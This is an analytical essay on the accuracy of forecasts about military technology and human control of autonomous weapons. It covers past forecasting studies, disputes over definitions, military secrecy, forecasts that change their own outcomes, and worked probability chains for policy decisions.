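Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Many of the failed forecasts were presumably right about the event but wrong about the date.

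The scoring rule explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results, because they also used different kinds of forecast. Fye and colleagues covered technology in general and excluded forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead. Some forecasters also predict dates much more accurately. Kott and Perconti cite the TechCast project, whose ten-year forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption were typically off by one to three years. On a ten-year forecast, a three-year error would just pass the 30% rule.

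Forecast accuracy also varies by subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel rated fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including defence. Albright suspects that computers were easier to forecast because their falling cost and growing power were already clear trends in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why.

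These results suggest that forecasts of military software deserve more trust than forecasts of the vehicles that will carry it. They also suggest that a forecast's date is less reliable than its content, which is a problem for anyone planning safeguards. Suppose a forecaster expects most drone operators to lose the ability to refuse a strike by 2035, and it happens in 2028. The forecast would count as a success under Kott and Perconti's rule, but a government that had scheduled new safeguards for 2033 would be five years late.

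### O'Hanlon's review of his own forecasts

O'Hanlon supplied 33 of the predictions that Kott and Perconti scored, more than any other source. In 2000 he predicted how fast 29 types of military technology would advance by 2020, rating each "moderate", "high" or "revolutionary". "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50% to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces would be able to do important things they could not even attempt before. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018), he compared his ratings with what had happened.

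| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Same grade in 2018 | Higher grade | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) calls the estimates "mostly correct". He left 19 of the 29 grades (66%) unchanged. However, answering "moderate" every time would have matched his revised grades for 24 technologies (83%). Such a forecast would still have been useless, because it would have missed all five technologies that advanced fastest. O'Hanlon correctly predicted that two of those five, computer hardware and software, would be revolutionary, which was more useful to a planner than his 17 other correct forecasts on technologies such as explosives and ship design.

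The forecaster later revised all eight of his "high" grades, lowering seven, including those for chemical sensors and non-lethal weapons, and raising the one for robotics to "revolutionary". He had studied technologies one at a time, so he underestimated the effect of combining small computers, sensors and radios in one machine, a mistake an engineer might have caught. He also didn't foresee how much the attacks of September 2001 would increase the American military's demand for drones, but hardly anyone could have.

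These are one person's grades of his own work, on a scale he admits is subjective. They are still a useful warning about AI and human control, because a forecaster who studies a targeting program, a cheap drone and a jammer separately may think each looks manageable.

### Predictions about autonomy that left out the decision

About ten of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements concern machines that take over part of finding or attacking targets. Some predict munitions that home in on tanks autonomously, swarms of armed drones that destroy many ground targets, and sensors that recognise targets without sending the data elsewhere. The most direct comes from Peters's novel: "A gun will automatically acquire a target and automatically fire."

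None of these statements specifies who decides to attack. When Peters's novel came out in 1991, ships already carried guns that could do what he described. His prediction is equally true of a gun whose crew can halt it, a gun that nobody is watching, and a gun that fires by itself only after an officer has approved automatic firing. An assessor would have to score all three the same, although they leave people with very different amounts of control.

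One statement elsewhere in the list does mention a person. The magazine article predicted that commanders would direct attacks by clicking on target icons on a screen, which is fairly close to how American headquarters now use Maven. But the prediction covers only how quickly a commander can order an attack, not how the commander would know that the icon stood for a tank or whether there would be time to ask.

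Kott and Perconti write that the five sources also contained many forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020, some of them remarkably accurate, but that these fell outside their study of technology. Some of these forecasts may have concerned human control, but nobody has scored them.

### Predictions that did mention human control

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". It scheduled full autonomy, including automatic attacks on targets, for fiscal years 2025 to 2047. People would still be able to override the machine or reduce its autonomy at any time.

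That period has only just begun, so events can't prove the date wrong for another two decades. The air force also made lethal autonomy conditional on leaders settling the legal and ethical questions, so if they never approve it, the forecast will not have been wrong. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan after less than five years.

The move to "on the loop" has gone further for flying than for firing, at least officially. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an air force colonel wants one pilot to oversee a fleet of small drones that mostly fly themselves, but expects a human to keep deciding on airstrikes. In March 2026, the head of US Central Command took the same position on firing. Anyone scoring the 2009 forecast would have to decide whether it was about flying or firing.

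The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (March 2011) described the move from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on the evidence of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". But the ministry expected testing to be slow and very expensive. It also thought a machine would probably need "some form of artificial intelligence" to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. It wrote that most estimates put such AI 5 to 15 years away, or between 2016 and 2026.

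This was quite a good forecast of AI in general. By 2026 language models could plan and carry out long tasks from a broad instruction, and the ministry was also right that civilian developers would probably develop this ability first. But its definition of an autonomous system required more, including human-level understanding of the situation, and there is no public evidence that any weapon has this.

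The ministry's forecast of human control was less accurate outside Britain. The ministry expected people to keep intervening at key stages of armed missions, apart from some niche tasks, until AI could judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. Russia's V2U reportedly chooses its own targets already, though nobody claims it can make that judgment. For Britain itself the forecast may well have held, since the ministry had no plans at the time for weapons without human intervention.

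The definition behind this forecast didn't last either. The UK Ministry of Defence moved its drone doctrine into *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* and acknowledged that other countries defined autonomous weapons differently, according to Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. The ministry has since withdrawn that doctrine too, as Watts told Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. If a 2011 forecast of when autonomous weapons would arrive used the British definition, there is no longer a current British doctrine to judge it by.

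The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has more than 34,000 signatures, was bolder. It said that deploying weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention would be feasible "within years, not decades". That looks right, since the swarm test reported near Bakhmut came about nine years later and the V2U about ten. But some air-defence guns, and arguably the Harpy, already fitted the letter's definition in 2015. The prediction is only interesting if it refers to weapons that can search more widely and distinguish more kinds of target, which the definition doesn't mention.

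The same letter, as reprinted in The Conversation's *Open letter*, predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", presumably meaning cheap and everywhere. So far, that description fits remotely piloted drones much better. Only about 0.5% of the drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024 had AI guidance, and even with it a pilot usually picks the target. "Tomorrow" has no date, so the prediction could still come true.

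In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) wrote that letting a machine decide whether a specific target met the criteria for an attack was "still several years away". Cummings, a former navy pilot who also ran the experiment with four simulated drones, explained this forecast by sorting tasks by the reasoning they require. Keeping an aircraft level takes skill, and following a checklist takes rules. A pilot needs knowledge when no rule quite fits, and expert judgment in the most uncertain situations. Computers did well at the first two kinds of task and poorly at the others. Cummings's test case was for a drone to tell that it had found a particular person and that a strike would kill nobody else, which drones could not do in 2017.

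The V2U was reportedly deployed eight years after Cummings's forecast, so her date was reasonable, although choosing a vehicle to attack is easier than her test case. Some of her reasons have held up better than others. Language models now complete programming tasks that take people many hours and that no checklist covers. But she also warned that software would be brittle when conditions differed from its training, and camouflage and decoys still caused problems in Anthropic's drone tests. She distinguished what such systems could do from whether armies would use them, and worried that armies would use them before anyone had tested them properly.

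Only Watts and Bode (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050*, made the decline of human control their main prediction. They thought killer robots with human-like intelligence were unlikely by 2050, if ever, but expected control to shrink as narrower AI made weapons faster and operators' work more demanding. They repeated their air-defence study's finding that control over particular decisions to fire was sometimes already "essentially meaningless".

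This argument doesn't rely on the British ministry's assumption that people would stay in charge until machines could match their judgment. The evidence since 2021 mostly fits the argument. Software reportedly sped up targeting in the war against Iran, though it only recommends targets. The doubts about human-like AI look weaker after the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, but the argument doesn't depend on those doubts.

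The forecast's main weakness is that it predicts a decline in human control without giving a way to measure it. If an air-defence crew's control was already meaningless in 2021, it can hardly decline further. A version that could be scored in 2050 might predict the share of engagements in which the crew has less than ten seconds to intervene, or the share of weapons that work this way.

### What the forecasters missed

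Even a perfect score on published predictions can hide a large failure, because nobody loses points for a technology that they never thought of. Kott and Perconti call such a miss just as serious as a false prediction but did not try to count them. On their figures, about 62 of the 81 predictions came true. The share of important new technologies that the forecasters foresaw depends on how many others appeared:

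20 unforeseen technologies: 62 ÷ (62 + 20) ≈ 76%

60 unforeseen technologies: 62 ÷ (62 + 60) ≈ 51%

Nobody knows the real number, and it would depend on what counts as one technology.

O'Hanlon considers his worst omission to be the vulnerability of military computers to attack, which was perhaps the most important development between 2000 and 2020. Peters and the think-tank report both partly foresaw it, predicting viruses that could destroy distant computers through a network. This supports Kott and Perconti's advice to combine several forecasters, although a reader in the 1990s would have had little reason to take a novelist's prediction of viruses more seriously than a novelist's prediction of electromagnetic guns.

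The failure to foresee huge numbers of cheap drones was more widespread. Forecasters in the 1990s foresaw many elements of this change, including swarms of armed drones, palm-sized drones that scout ahead of front-line troops, and a miniature weapon with which one soldier could destroy a tank. But none of the 81 statements mentions a drone's price, mass production or parts from consumer electronics. As late as 2018, O'Hanlon wrote that the great changes in drones and other robots were confined to important but "niche" areas of war.

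Some later forecasts came closer. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence imagined cheap drones swamping an enemy's air defences, though it worried more that complex drones would cost as much as crewed aircraft. In 2017 Cummings noted that people were arming commercial drones and that terrorists might soon buy very capable ones online. But she expected small companies' drones to compete with advanced military ones mainly in surveillance and communications, not to become the dominant weapons on a front line.

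Forecasters who misjudge the price of a weapon can easily misjudge how much control people will have over it. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 correctly predicted what a small attack drone could do but overestimated its price, and so expected an army to buy a tenth as many as it later did. If the number of people checking targets and the number of requests from each drone matched the forecast, those people would have a tenth of the predicted time for each decision.

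The 81 statements also include nothing like Lavender, a program that searches a population's phone records for suspected fighters. They do describe target-recognition software and screens that show a commander every enemy vehicle. A forecaster who thought of targeting as finding tanks would not have asked how an analyst could check whether a person named by the program was a fighter.

Other surprises have helped people keep control. None of the 81 statements mentions the fibre-optic cables that let drone pilots in Ukraine call off an attack despite jamming. Someone who had correctly predicted heavy jamming but not the cables would have expected those pilots to lose that ability.

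## Limits that no forecasting method removes

A wider mix of forecasters might have predicted some of these surprises, but other difficulties are inherent in the subject and affect panels, trend lines and wargames alike. Governments disagree about what counts as human control, and armies hide how they exercise it. Forecasts influence the people whose behavior they predict. Each step from AI capability to human control is uncertain, and these uncertainties compound, making the result much less certain than any single step.

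### Governments would score the same strike differently

In the swarm attack that a Ukrainian drone maker described near Bakhmut, people chose a field and software chose the targets. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that an army would carry out a strike without human control by that year. Campaigners would say that it happened. Israel told UN delegates in 2018 that "humans are always those who decide", because people decide to use the weapon, and on that view nobody lost control. China's paper of the same year described autonomous weapons as systems that evolve by themselves and that nobody can stop, so the swarm might not count as one at all. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, depends on who does the scoring:

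Control lost: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

Control kept: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The first score is good, and the second is far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

Even a single government can have more than one standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British rules on military AI that require "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control. Someone who can halt a swarm but can't see what it is attacking arguably has oversight without control. The list of requirements is also growing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) adds that operators need to notice when they are too tired, stressed or distracted to judge well, and that heavy use of AI seems to weaken this ability, but weapons' logs don't record whether operators notice.

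UN diplomats dropped a requirement that an inspector could have checked and kept a phrase about human control that is hard to score. In June, the UN draft included specific measures for putting human judgment and control into practice, according to Bode (2026). In September, the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) points out that the adopted report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

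Counting supportive governments is no more reliable. Human Rights Watch put the number in favour of negotiations at 76 in September. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a November figure of 98, but this also includes states that are only open to a binding instrument, so some of the apparent rise may come from the difference in wording.

The best remedy is to ask the same question under two or three named definitions and publish the answers side by side. A forecaster might answer 70% under the campaigners' definition and 2% under Israel's, and readers could then see how much the forecast depends on the definition. The organisers should also save the full text of each definition, because ministries sometimes withdraw them, as Britain's did.

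### Outsiders can't see who decided

The evidence left by a strike may not show whether a person or software chose the target. For example, two identical drones could hit two trucks on the same road, one watched by a pilot until impact and the other chosen by software. The craters would look the same, and so might the videos that the army posts online. Even the wreckage may not settle the question, as with the Zaporizhzhia strike.

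Wood and colleagues acknowledge that writing about secret military systems takes "educated guesswork", and they extrapolate from public information. Much of that information comes from the companies selling the technology. They observe that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of the software company Palantir without scrutiny. They also note that the reliability of Clearview AI's facial recognition, which the company has offered to Ukraine, remains unclear.

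Secrecy can also create a false trend. Suppose an army carries out 40 strikes a year without human approval, and outside investigators get better at recognising them:

First year: 40 strikes × 5% recognised = 2 reports

Fifth year: 40 strikes × 25% recognised = 10 reports

Anyone who extrapolated from the reports would conclude that such strikes had increased fivefold. In fact, nothing had changed except the investigators' skill.

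People who forecast the rules face the same obstacle. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises the Washington Post's account of the September session. The UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came faster than small delegations could follow. The Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks.

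Armies could make their records checkable later without publishing them now. On the day of a strike, an army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the log, which is a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Years later, a panel with security clearance could open the log and confirm that it was the original. This would expose later tampering, but it wouldn't reveal strikes that the army never logged or show whether the person who pressed "approve" had looked at the screen. Defence ministries could also run forecasting tournaments among cleared staff and score the forecasts against secret records. That would help the ministries learn, but the public couldn't check the results.

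### Forecasts can change what they predict

In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) takes this figure from the researcher Nancy Kanwisher, who argued that planning for the worst case can make other disasters more likely. Surprise-attack scenarios encouraged governments to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert and to build decision procedures around speed, which left leaders less time to decide and raised the risk of an accidental launch. The scenarios probably weren't the only cause of this hurry, since each side's missiles could reach the other in about half an hour.

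Brookings' *Is the U.S. military's futurism obsession hurting national security?*, by the same two authors, gives a newer example. When China and Russia tested hypersonic weapons, the United States responded by pushing ahead with its own instead of concentrating on arms control. The article warns that such reactions can spiral out of control.

For autonomous weapons, a forecast could work in the same way by convincing one army that its rival is about to delegate. Suppose that the rival has a 30% chance of delegating if everyone expects restraint, and that each 10 points in a published forecast add 4 points to that chance:

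actual chance = 0.3 + 0.4 × published forecast

Suppose publishing a forecast changes the outcome, so that the true probability is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the forecast. Publishing 30% would then make the true figure 42%. Only a forecast of 50% would be exactly right, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, but publishing it would make the probability 20 points higher than if everyone expected restraint. The most accurate forecast is therefore not the safest one, and nobody has measured the real value of the 0.4.

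A warning can also help prevent the outcome it describes. In 1995, before armies had widely fielded blinding laser weapons, governments banned them under the same UN convention that now covers the Geneva talks. Nobody can say how many soldiers such lasers would have blinded without the ban. On 18 November 2026, three days before the Geneva conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. If the warning leads governments to act and control survives, a scorer who reads it as a prediction will mark it wrong because the loss of control did not happen.

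An inaccurate warning can still change policy. Montgomery and Nelson recall that President Clinton increased biodefence spending after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. President Reagan asked how secure the nuclear command system was after watching the film *WarGames*.

Conditional forecasts solve part of this problem. A campaigner could predict that by 2032 operators will have less than ten seconds per strike in armies that set no minimum staffing, and more in armies that do. Governments can act on the warning without making it false. If some armies adopt the rule and others don't, both parts of the forecast can be scored, but the armies that adopt it will probably be more careful anyway, so the rule may not explain the difference.

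### Images of future war and the interests behind them

Governments and advocacy groups also use their expectations of future war to argue about rules. Russia told the UN in 2019 that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, while Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that machines lack the compassion that holds soldiers back from killing civilians. A rule that keeps people involved may lead to more deaths if machines aim better than people, but better aim doesn't settle the question if compassion matters most. Israel expects people always to be in charge, which would make a new rule on human control unnecessary.

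Such images also provoke investment and competition, according to Bareis and Bächle. But the countries most likely to build these weapons are generally the ones that resist regulation, so they may choose the images that suit their plans. If so, a better forecast would have less effect on how they vote than on the arguments they give.

Marsh, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, contrasts the images that armed forces and campaigners prefer. An American military official said of robots: "They don't go hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." A critic of the weapons described marines in Iraq who raised their guns at insurgents in an alley, saw that the insurgents were carrying a coffin, took off their helmets and let them pass. Each side picked a situation in which its argument is strongest. A forecaster would need to know how often each kind of situation occurs in war, which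 can't be learned from either story.

Companies that sell autonomous weapons benefit if buyers think the technology is inevitable and manageable. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Benjamin Tallis of the defence company Helsing presented these weapons as an evolution of ordinary command, in which officers have always delegated limited tasks. Austria's ambassador called the present an "Oppenheimer moment" that requires decisive action.

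Armed forces have budgets and careers at stake. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the new American command is meant to fix a purchasing system that is too slow for the technology. Once the command exists, its officers will have a professional reason to forecast that the country needs more autonomy, while officers who fly crewed jets have a reason to forecast the opposite.

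Campaigners need to convey urgency to win attention and donations. In September, Human Rights Watch described the support for negotiations as the strongest momentum yet for a treaty under the convention. Its count of supporters may well have been right, but Russia's veto in November mattered more.

A forecast that serves the forecaster's interests can still be right, but those interests affect how much weight its agreement with other forecasts deserves. If a manufacturer and a campaigner both expect autonomous weapons to spread soon, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because an early date helps the manufacturer sell and the campaigner raise the alarm. An admission that hurts the speaker, such as a manufacturer's report that its drone confuses tractors with tanks, deserves more weight.

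### How uncertainty multiplies along the chain

Even honest forecasters with good definitions and open records would be unsure about each link in the chain. Take an army that may adopt a drone able to find and attack vehicles by itself. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real army:

P(capable) × P(fielded if capable) × P(control nominal if fielded) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

A careful forecaster would give a range for each input:

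All three at their lowest: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10

All three at their highest: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53

The answer is somewhere between one in ten and slightly better than even. To see where the spread comes from, change one input at a time and leave the other two at their central values:

| Input that changes | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is capable | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| The army fields it, if capable | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.18 to 0.36 |
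| Control is nominal, if fielded | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.16 to 0.38 |

The two inputs that depend mainly on human decisions each spread the result four to five times as widely as the technical input does. If engineers proved that the technical probability was exactly 0.9, the overall range would shrink only from 0.10–0.53 to 0.11–0.50. Most of the public data comes from test ranges and AI benchmarks, and it informs the technical input, which contributes least to the spread.

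The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme by chance. If every value within each range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, the result falls between about 0.15 and 0.41 nine times out of ten. But the inputs may well be correlated. A government losing a war has reasons to field the drone sooner and to give each operator more drones, so high values for fielding and nominal control could easily occur together.

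### Whether such forecasts are still useful

A range from 10% to 53% could suggest that forecasting human control is a waste of time, and the history of military prediction gives some support to that view. Lawrence Freedman's *The Future of War*, which Schake introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes how often and how badly people have misjudged future wars. RAND's *Peering into the Crystal Ball* attributes such errors to a focus on technology that neglects politics, law, public opinion and media coverage, which also constrain how states fight. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90% chance that AI would match people between 2005 and 2025. He later called that estimate "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

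The military historian Michael Howard set a lower standard. According to War on the Rocks, he thought the purpose of looking ahead is to avoid getting the future terribly wrong. A wide forecast range can meet that standard, because both ends of the range may lead to the same decision.

Suppose a government could require a minimum number of reviewers for each group of drones, and that this would lower the chance of nominal control from 0.7 to 0.3. The rule costs 10 units whether or not the drones arrive, and nominal control would do 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is:

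Lowest chances of capability and fielding: 0.8 × 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 100 ≈ 13

Highest chances: 0.95 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 100 ≈ 30

The rule is worth its cost in both cases, so the government doesn't need to settle when the drones will arrive. But if the rule only lowered the chance from 0.7 to 0.6, the benefit would be between about 3 and 8 units, and the rule would never be worth its cost. The government would learn more from an experiment with reviewers than from another forecast of the technology. Part of the wide range also comes from a choice the government hasn't made yet, rather than from something forecasters have failed to find out.

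Some decisions don't need a probability. Montgomery and Nelson describe Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American officials had to respond to a fictional smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals couldn't handle a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash, which was worth knowing however unlikely the attack was. An army could use a similar exercise to test whether its staff can still choose targets when the software fails.

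Such exercises can also mislead, because people tend to fixate on the scenario they have seen. Montgomery and Nelson recommend using several scenarios, including dull ones, and avoiding heroic assumptions about technology or about how smoothly armies will adopt it. The Replicator programme's slow deliveries supported their caution about adoption, but their caution about technology has held up less well. They advised against assuming machine-learning methods that didn't yet exist. A planner who followed that advice strictly in 2020 might have excluded AI agents that write drone software, which are now in use. Planners could include a technical surprise in at least one scenario and follow the advice in the rest.

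Early indicators, like those that Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, chose for Foretell, can narrow a range over time, and they can cover rules on human control as well. Washington had not published its revised directive on autonomous weapons by late September 2026. Xinhua's Tan notes that the 2023 version contains several provisions similar to those cut from the UN text. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an army heading for nominal control is twice as likely to drop such provisions as one that isn't. If the Pentagon dropped them, the forecaster would update the last link and then the whole chain:

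P(control nominal if fielded): 0.5 × 2 ÷ (0.5 × 2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Whole chain: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.36

If the Pentagon kept them, the estimate should fall, though less far if it also cut the staff who check compliance.
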